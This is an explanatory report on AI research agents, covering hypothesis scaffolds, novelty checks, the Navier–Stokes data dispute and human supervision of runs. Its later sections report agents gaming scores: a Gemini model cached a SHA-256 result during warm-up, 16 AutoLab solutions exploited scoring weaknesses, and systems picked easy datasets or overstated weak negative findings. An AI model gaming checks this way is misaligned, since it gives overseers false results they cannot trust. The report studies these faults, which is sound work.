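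Cards make failures harder to disguise, but an agent could still fill a hundred of them with safe predictions. Asking for a probability with each prediction would help reveal this, since an agent that is 95% sure of everything in a run has taken few risks. Another drawback is that the stored preferences steer the agent toward what the user already likes.

### Auditing the agent's beliefs

Agents sometimes notice that the evidence contradicts a hypothesis and keep it anyway. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, found that this error accounted for roughly a quarter of one agent's failures on two tests. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, keeps an explicit record of what the agent believes and why:

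1. It stores the hypotheses in a tree and labels every experiment as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each of them.

2. After each new experiment, it checks all the hypotheses against all the data. The model then assigns them probabilities that add up to 1.

3. It gives the agent a summary of the leading hypotheses, the conflicts that remain and the directions nobody has explored.

4. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the model drafts four and picks one for its support in the data and the novelty of its direction.

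5. When the agent first submits an answer, it sees the whole tree and can confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments.

A test of this kind of system has to stop the model from answering from memory, which NewtonBench does by altering the laws of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the agent has to recover a hidden equation by choosing its own experiments. In one example, gravity weakens with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so doubling the distance reduces the force to 35% of its original value instead of the 25% Newton's law predicts. An agent that answers with Newton's law gets the task wrong, and one well-chosen experiment is enough to reveal the error.

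Yu and colleagues gave each method the same experimental budget. The table shows how often each recovered the correct equation. The simple agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The middle column gives the better of two other scaffolds.

| Model | Simple agent | Best other scaffold | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
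| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

Drafting several candidates explains only part of the gain. A scaffold that also drafts four hypotheses but keeps no tree reached 49.9% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It used about 21,400 tokens per task, compared with 10,200 for EpiCompass, though that count is preliminary.

EpiCompass does more to correct beliefs than to widen the search. With the same model, the share of runs in which the agent kept a belief despite recognising contrary evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8% (about 41 to 36 of 243 runs). Evidently, a list of unexplored directions doesn't guarantee that the agent finds a good hypothesis in any of them.

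Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations either. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on working out the laws of motion in simulated worlds. The strongest of the eleven frontier models tested passed only half of the worlds. With EpiCompass, Gemini-3.7-Flash predicted the particles' paths about ten times as accurately, but the score for its written explanations fell from 0.539 to 0.506.

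These tests are also easier than open-ended research in one important way. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables matter. A scientist who wants to know why flies prefer some plants isn't given this information. The altered laws are a good test of whether an agent can give up a remembered answer, but not of whether it would find a question worth asking.

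### Does the workflow matter?

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop prescribing how an agent does research. It says agents such as Claude Code are now capable enough that their environment matters more: what the agent can access, what it can't change, how it gets feedback and how much it may spend. It cites a benchmark of 40 research tasks in ten fields, on which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, used on their own, outperformed every specialised research system tested.

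Their system has few stages. One session prepares the software. A second reads the ranked results of earlier rounds and writes several hypotheses, and separate sessions then pursue one hypothesis each. Those sessions can see earlier rounds but not one another's current work, so that they don't all adopt the first promising idea. They submit solutions to a scoring program they can't read or edit. Within these limits, each session chooses its own methods.

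EurekAgent set records on three mathematics problems for an average of less than $17 each in API fees. The cheapest record, for packing 26 circles, cost $11 and improved the best result only from 2.635986 to 2.635999. On a GPU programming task, the agent's code ran about 4% faster than the best human version. All the tasks had a score, so the results support the argument for optimisation but do not cover open-ended research.

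Other evidence also suggests that detailed workflows can hinder agents. Wen's human-written workflows made agents worse, Smith's minimal prompt beat the full scaffold, and AutoDiscovery's tree search lost its advantage when the model improved. EpiCompass is the best counterexample, since it raised accuracy for all three models. Its smallest gain, 5.6 points over the simple agent, came with the model that was already the most accurate. This suggests that better models need less structure, but three models are too few to establish that.

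EurekAgent also has a workflow, with separate stages for proposing and implementing ideas, so the disagreement is about which rules to keep. Hidden scoring programs, isolated sessions and uneditable predictions are worth keeping as models improve, because they don't depend on the developer knowing how to do the research. Rules for choosing the next hypothesis do depend on that knowledge, so developers should retest them with each new model.

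### Which design for which task

The costs below come from different models and tasks, so they indicate scale and aren't a price comparison.

| Design | Suitable task | Compute | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search on a score | A clear metric and quick tests | About 24 hours of GPU time per MLE-bench run | Low: check the winner on held-out data |
| Search for surprise | A rich dataset and no set question | 500 hypotheses at 75 seconds each, about 10 hours in sequence | High: check each surprise for errors and precedents |
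| Tournament or population | Ideas that experiments can't quickly settle | In ASCollab, 640 reports and 1,280 reviews per dataset | High: specialists should rank a sample without seeing the judge's scores |
| Experiment cards | A long series of experiments on one system | Almost none | Moderate: read the cards and look for safe predictions |
| Audited tree | An unknown mechanism and cheap experiments | About 10,000 tokens per NewtonBench task | Moderate: check the labels behind the final answer |
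| Designed environment | A scored task and a capable agent | Less than $17 in API fees per mathematics problem, on average | Low during the run, but someone has to build a secure scoring program |

Reviewing the findings of a surprise search can easily take longer than running it. If a search returns 100 findings and a specialist needs ten minutes for each, the review takes almost 17 hours. Before starting a large run, it makes sense to decide how many findings people can check and to set the budget accordingly.

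Changing the reasoning effort or the prompt can add some variety without any search. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity* analysed over 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the distance between ideas by 13 to 36%. Verbalized sampling at low effort increased it at least as much with 80 to 100% fewer reasoning tokens, and model judges detected no loss of quality. It is still unknown whether the extra distance is scientifically meaningful.

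For an open-ended question, a sensible first design is a handful of isolated sessions with different starting directions, a shared log of what earlier rounds tried, and a card for each prediction. This design needs no tree and no judge. If the ideas still cluster after two or three rounds, a quality-diversity search is a sensible next step. If the ideas are varied but the agent keeps pursuing ones that have failed, an audited tree is more likely to help.

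## Checking whether a hypothesis is already known

Even a well-organised search for hypotheses can rediscover published results. A precedent search checks whether someone has already proposed or shown a result. It can find a precedent but can't prove that none exists, so a hypothesis that passes may still not be new.

Suppose the gardening society's agent proposes that plain-looking plants get more visits from flies when they grow beside wild carrot, because the carrot's flat flower heads draw the flies in. Different fields often have different names for the same idea. Ecologists call an attractive neighbour a "magnet species", gardeners talk about companion planting, and agricultural researchers study "insectary plants". A search for "wild carrot increases fly visits" could miss all three bodies of work, so the agent should start by writing out the claim in each field's terms, using both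 Latin and common names. It should also search for the opposite claim, since someone may have found that wild carrot lures flies away from its neighbours.

The search should then go beyond journal papers. Patents sometimes describe results that never appeared in a paper, theses contain chapters not published elsewhere, and data deposits may hold the relevant measurements without making any claim about them. Checking the papers that the closest paper cites, and those that cite it, can lead to work that uses different terms.

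Next, the agent compares each close match with the claim on the plants and insects, the cause, the mechanism, the direction of the effect and the conditions. This shows which parts of the claim are new, which a single similarity score can't do. An earlier paper might report more flies near wild carrot but attribute them to its scent, in which case only the explanation would be new. If the paper instead described the same mechanism in fennel, only the plant would be new.

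Specialists should be consulted last because their time is scarce, and they should see the claim with its closest matches. They may know of unpublished work and failed attempts. Asking them "Where would you expect to have seen this before?" is probably better than asking "Is this new?", and an experiment described below shows why.

### What a search agent can find

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for science, has an agent called Owl (originally "Has Anyone") for precedent searches. According to Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude*, Owl searches across fields and emphasises recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Recall matters because a single missed paper can make the answer to a precedent search wrong, whereas five good papers can be enough for someone who wants an introduction to a subject.

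FutureHouse's agents repeatedly form a smaller hypothesis that bears on the question, search for evidence, judge its quality and decide what to search for next. For the wild carrot claim, an agent might look up fly visits to wild carrot, come across the term "magnet species" and search for that. FutureHouse reports that its agents answer questions significantly less accurately without this step. However, Anthropic sells the model behind the agents, and its page gives no figures for how often Owl misses a precedent.

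An episode from October 2025 shows how much a model can find. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a post about Erdős problem 339, which someone had solved 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes a stronger claim by Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

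As The Decoder points out, Weil's post sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Bloom, who collects the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

On Bloom's website, "open" means that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 corrected this specialist's list in ten places, which is useful because it can save mathematicians from working on solved problems. The episode is also a reason to ask more than one specialist. But it doesn't show how often such searches fail, since nobody knows how many of the other "open" problems also had published solutions.

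### Looking for the sources of AI-written proposals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, studied the earlier work that novelty checks miss. They asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the code from the 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Four were example proposals from that study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist.

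The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a significant part of it came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and checked with the source papers' authors by email, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Adding the cases in which no author could be reached brings the total to 18, or 36%.

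Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 documents that earlier studies had presented as examples of their systems' work. The other seven were among the 36 fresh proposals, a rate of 19%. One of the published examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", so a search for the new term would probably have missed it.

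Experts in the 2024 study rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones and didn't notice that this example had a precedent. They were scoring novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source. It therefore helps to ask specialists where they would expect to have seen an idea.

Experts who suspect copying can also overestimate similarity. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the score by two points or more, and the 24% figure includes those corrections. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. Gupta and Pruthi didn't have anyone search human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show whether models copy more than people do. It also covers only one field, and the model it used is now old.

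### How well automated checks work

The documents that scored 5 had all passed an automated novelty check. In the version that Gupta and Pruthi used for their fresh proposals, a model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar and collects up to 100 papers in at most ten rounds. It then compares the proposal with each of the ten most relevant papers. This check discards only about 1% of proposals.

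To measure how much such checks miss, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then tested whether two models could detect the copying under different conditions, using a somewhat shorter search than the original check.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
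| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the source in front of them, so the main problem was finding the source. If they recognised retrieved papers just as well, the search must have found the right one about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

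The bottom row of the table is a reason to distrust novelty scores that a model gives without searching. GPT-4o may have done better in that row only because it wrote the disguised versions itself.

Each disguised proposal came from a single paper, which should make the source easier to find than when an agent combines several. Current models can search for longer and probably do better. But every proposal in the test was a copy, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often a check wrongly rejects a new idea.

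Users can measure how often a checker passes known ideas as new, and how often it rejects new ideas as known, in their own field. They can have a model disguise 50 known papers and mix them with 50 papers that appeared after the checking model's training ended. If the search covers only earlier work, the recent papers should mostly pass. Any recent papers that are rejected are worth reading, since some may have a real precedent.

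### Why most ideas that pass may still be known

A search that catches most known hypotheses can still let through more known hypotheses than new ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are new. The search catches 80% of the 90 known ones, so 18 get through. It wrongly rejects 5% of the new ones, so 9.5 get through on average. Only about 35% of the 27.5 hypotheses that pass are new.

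In general, if n is the share of candidates that are new, c the share of known ones that the search catches and r the share of new ones that it wrongly rejects, then

share new among those that pass = n(1 − r) / [n(1 − r) + (1 − n)(1 − c)]

The table keeps n at 10% and r at 5%. Its first two rows use the catch rates from Gupta and Pruthi's test.

| Known ideas caught | Known ideas that pass | New ideas that pass | Share new |
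|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 43.8 | 9.5 | 18% |
| 68.5% | 28.4 | 9.5 | 25% |
| 80% | 18 | 9.5 | 35% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |

Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the share of new ideas among those that pass. Wrongly rejecting new ideas affects that share much less. If the search catches 95% of the known ideas but rejects 20% of the new ones, 64% of those that pass are still new. A strict check is usually worth it, although here it would throw away two of the ten new ideas.

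A second search also helps if it misses different papers from the first. Two independent searches that each catch 80% of known ideas would together catch 96%. But two searches of the same database with similar words tend to miss the same papers, so it's better to change the database or the vocabulary.

The starting share of new ideas matters just as much. If a better brief raised it from 10 to 30 in 100, 67% of the ideas that passed the 80% search would be new. The starting share also depends on how strictly we define "new". Gupta and Pruthi's experts initially called only 4% of the documents completely novel. The figure rises to 32% if we include documents with minor similarities to earlier work, and to 64% if we also include those with partial overlap.

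### What no search can reach

The only way to learn about unpublished work is to ask, and a group that is about to publish may prefer not to answer.

A model can also reproduce something from its training data without identifying the source. This is contamination, and it matters even if the result is correct, because people may credit the agent with reasoning it didn't do. A thorough search can still find the source if it is public, but not if it has since disappeared from the web or was never public.

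One test for contamination is to repeat the run with a model whose training ended before the source appeared, as Kosmos's developers did. If the older model gets the same result, the agent didn't need the source. If it fails, we learn little, because older models are usually weaker. Another test is to use newer problems, as in Anthropic's protein test.

Unpublished work may also reach a model through the researchers themselves, who use AI tools to write code, check arguments and edit drafts, often long before they publish. If the developer trains on those conversations, a later model might repeat an idea that outsiders could not find in print. Members of a Copenhagen group raised this possibility about the enzymes that Claude agents reported in 2026. A mathematician had raised it about OpenAI less than a month earlier.

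### The Navier–Stokes complaint

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read.

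Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, had spent about a year on a related problem involving the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, and Im's *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (2026).

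| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth outside force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the internal model it later uses |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and starts its agents |
| 5 September | The agents reach their Navier–Stokes result |
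| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce their Euler result |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, quotes Buckmaster's complaint. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions or given it access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI used his work, and wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything" (quoted in the blog post *your data never left your computer*, 2026).

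OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It said it could not rule out, but considered unlikely, that de-identified data (data with details such as names removed) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* notes that denying that anyone accessed specific user data is narrower than denying that the data contributed to training.

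OpenAI says the rumour influenced it, and that it first thought Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself. News that someone has solved a hard problem is useful even without details, because it suggests that the problem is worth a large budget.

The use of an outside force is harder to interpret. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to this approach after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem. Two versions allow an outside force, so the agents could have got the idea from the problem statement. OpenAI also argues that the Euler results differ, since its agents found a breakdown without an outside force. That makes it less likely that the agents copied the pair's Euler proof, but it doesn't rule out influence on the Navier–Stokes proof, which does use a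 force.

Crediting earlier published work was also a problem. Buckmaster says his approach built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026), relying on her memory and Wayback Machine copies, found that OpenAI's first PDF did not cite the two mathematicians and that a version from later the same day did. Verifying a proof in Lean can't show who first had the idea.

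### Which records could settle the question

Under OpenAI's policy, research drafts can enter training data. The company may train on content from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). It excludes business accounts by default (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that it's unclear which type of account Buckmaster had.

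De-identification makes an audit harder. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says the company separates conversations from user accounts before training on them. An auditor therefore couldn't just look up Buckmaster's name in the training data and would have to search for passages from his drafts.

| Question | Record that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have trained on the drafts? | The account type and data settings on the date of each session | Whether it did |
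| Did the drafts enter the training data? | A search of the data behind each version of the model for distinctive passages | Whether the data included rewritten or summarised versions |
| Did the agents read the pair's work during the run? | A log of every page and file they opened | What the model had learned beforehand |
| Did a person give the agents a hint? | All prompts with their times, and staff messages about the rumour | What people said in conversation |
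| Where did the main idea first appear? | The 2.7 million messages that the agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes | Whether training had suggested it |

OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to all its prompts, but that would help with only part of this. The most direct test would be to train a version of the model without user data and give it the same prompts. If it found a similar proof, the drafts weren't necessary, though they could still have contributed to the original result. The test would be expensive. OpenAI estimated that an effort like the original would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science, and that presumably doesn't include training another model.

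An outside reviewer could examine the records without publishing either side's private material. NPR reports that OpenAI has since set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and release its results, but the group could settle a dispute like this one only if OpenAI gave it access to training records.

The law may do little to protect ideas that researchers enter into a model. Im explains that terms of service may allow a company to keep and use what people enter, and that sharing a secret with a model might forfeit trade-secret protection. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not the ideas or methods in it. The US Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that make misleading privacy claims.

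Researchers can partly protect themselves by checking their data settings before sharing a draft, and by keeping dated copies of the draft and of what they entered into each tool. Buckmaster still uses AI tools but no longer enters ideas he considers original, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He also points out that grant reviewers may use language models to summarise proposals, so a researcher's ideas could reach a model even if the researcher never uses one.

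## Supervising the run and judging the results

A hypothesis may be new if a search finds no precedent for it, but it may still be false. Agents can test their own hypotheses, but often not well enough for anyone to trust the results without checking them. Specialists have little time, so they need to know when reviewing the work is most useful.

### Where a person can step in

A person can approve the question before the run, review the work midway, choose among the finished candidates, or test the result, and each step catches different mistakes.

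| Point of review | What a person can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the question | A trivial question, or one the data can't answer | Perhaps an hour, before the run uses any computing time |
| Reviewing midway | A good idea dropped after a weak test, or a dead end | An hour or two each time, and the run may have to wait |
| Choosing among candidates | Poor experiments and overstated claims | About 50 minutes per project for a specialist |
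| Testing the result | Effects that don't hold up | About 100 hours for a small computing project, and often more in a laboratory |

The first two costs are rough estimates. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured the other two in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a study in which people carried out and reviewed 43 research ideas.

Developers disagree about how much human review a system should require, as Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) show in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Carl and Zochi, two systems for computer science research, need an expert's approval before the experiments and both before and after the write-up. Agent Laboratory lets users comment at any stage. Robin, which looks for new medical treatments, leaves the laboratory experiments to people. Kosmos does not let anyone intervene between cycles.

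OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, and OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

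The intervention figure is hard to interpret because it counts a one-word correction the same as a change of direction and can't show whether the task would have failed without help. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excluded much of the open-ended work.

Supervisors also have more to watch. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so nobody could have followed all of it closely.

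### A week of research without guidance

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when nobody steers the research. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. In this setup, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

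They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ too much from the data it was given to learn from. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 in API credits and access to graphics processors.

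The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality but only 1 out of 4 for clarity, so lack of originality wasn't its main problem. Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, when it still had 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

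Small tests miss most real effects, so a negative result from one is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose wild carrot really increases fly visits by half a standard deviation. If the gardening society compares ten gardens with wild carrot to ten without, a standard test at the 5% level will detect the effect only about 18% of the time. With 64 gardens in each group, the chance is 80%. An agent that tests six good ideas with ten gardens per group will probably discard most of them.

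Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before they started writing, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. It would be better for a person to make that decision.

The agents also made little use of the many criticisms they received. A reviewing subagent read successive drafts and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

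The AI reviews included most of the graders' main objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but also many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. A person reviewing the work midway could therefore help a great deal just by pointing out the one objection that calls for a new experiment. It is less clear whether the AI reviewer could replace that person, because it rejected every draft and so hasn't shown that it can recognise a good one.

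The personas agent used just over a third of its API budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though both could check their spending and had instructions to use the rest. One of them declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

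Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But at least one fault doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

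### Do agents change their minds?

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up individual hypotheses too easily, but neither started over with a new approach. Other work finds that agents hold on to hypotheses for too long. A 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues, cited in *EvoSCM* (2026), found that contrary results rarely cause an agent to really revise its hypotheses.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) traced the steps of an agent that planned its own work. The agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, but never wrote down what it believed or how the evidence had changed its beliefs. An agent can revise its beliefs without recording them, so the missing record doesn't prove that they stayed fixed, but it does keep a supervisor from telling which result led to which decision.

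The same work proposes a protocol in which the agent states how strongly it believes each hypothesis and links every change in that belief to a specific piece of evidence. Agents that used it completed the full cycle from hypothesis to updated belief. The resulting record makes a midway review quicker, though an agent can still link a bad judgement to a real result. EpiCompass, the audited tree described earlier, keeps a similar record.

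If an agent seems stuck, a supervisor could restart it without its history. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Final Scores* by running two copies of an agent from about halfway through a run. One continued normally, and the other started from the same solution but without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. For six of seven models, the copy with its history produced the better next version on average. In a smaller number of cases, the history preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent refining a mediocre solution. It therefore makes sense to keep the original running and start a fresh copy alongside it.

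A regular prompt to reconsider can also help. Li and colleagues had a model improve the scaffold automatically, and one of the rules it added was that the agent should check after every five saved versions whether progress had stalled and, if so, try a larger change. On one task, an agent that had been refining Python code switched to C after such a check, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. That agent could see from its score that progress had stopped, whereas in the shadow evaluations the only feedback was written reviews, which didn't lead the agents to start again.

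*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that an agent should ask the researcher a specific question when a problem is beyond its ability. That would save a lot of supervision, but only if the agent can detect when it needs help. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. Until agents judge their own work better, it is safer to decide in advance when the researcher will review the run, for example after the first results and whenever the agent proposes dropping its main hypothesis.

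### Why promising ideas lose value

Choosing among candidates takes little time if a specialist only has to read proposals, but a proposal is weak evidence of how well the idea will work. In the 2024 study mentioned earlier, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues then had people carry out some of those ideas to see whether the advantage would last.

In the study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen. The idea came from either a human expert (19 cases) or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 cases), and the researchers didn't know which. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

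| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance.

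The main reason seems to be that reviewers judge a proposal as if it will work. Once they had results, they could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. This doesn't directly explain the drop in novelty scores, since the methods hadn't changed. Perhaps a working method and its comparisons make it easier to see how much of an idea is familiar.

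Researchers also dropped attractive parts of some AI ideas because they were too expensive. In one idea, native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's answers, which had excited the reviewers of the proposal. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas and from none of the human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the overall result.

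Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. That probably doesn't explain the gap, since reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully the project followed the idea. The bigger limitations are that all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old.

On most measures, a proposal's score was only weakly related to the finished project's score. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting even tended to become projects rated less exciting. Running small pilot tests on several candidates is therefore better than picking a favourite from the proposals. The pilots should show whether a method can work at all, but they are usually too small to rule out a modest effect.

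### High scores from familiar methods

When a task has a score, the scaffold can choose the best candidate automatically. Li and colleagues ran seven models three times each on *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of 36 long technical tasks such as speeding up software and training small models. An agent starts with a working but deliberately slow or inaccurate solution and has two to twelve hours to improve it. A program scores the result from 0 to 1.

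The strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 in average score, but by only 0.122 when each model's best of three runs counted. Weaker models could often find a competitive solution, but not reliably, so a single run can misrepresent what an agent can do. Repeated runs get expensive, though. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, cost an average of about $90 per task.

Li and colleagues then examined how original the best solutions were. They took the top-scoring run for each of the 252 pairs of model and task and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories based on the code changes and the agent's journal. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined several known optimisations with a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel after people checked the candidates. Another 16 (6.3%) exploited a weakness in how the task was scored.

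One of the three novel solutions, from Kimi-K2.7-Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving and shifting the current frame to match. The parts were familiar, but combining them that way doesn't follow from standard approaches to the task. The other two came from GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0. Opus 4.7 produced none, though three cases are too few to show that better models are less original.

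The 1.2% figure may be too low. People checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, so they would have missed any novel solutions it had mislabelled. The analysis also excluded original methods that scored slightly worse than standard ones. And since the tasks reward only performance, agents had no reason to try anything new. The result fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents stay near known work, but it is better evidence about optimisation than about open-ended research.

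The 16 shortcuts show the risk of choosing solutions by score. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a digital fingerprint of some data. Its code stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. The score improved by 0.620, but the function was no faster. Someone who saw only the score would have picked this solution, though reading the code would probably have revealed the problem.

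### Faults that the finished paper hides

Even a careful reader can miss faults that don't appear in the paper. Luo and colleagues looked for four such faults in Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have learned the answer in training.

**Choosing easy tests.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. The AI Scientist chose easy ones 18% of the time when it was given no earlier results, and 47% of the time when it was given the best previous score for each dataset. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a selection.

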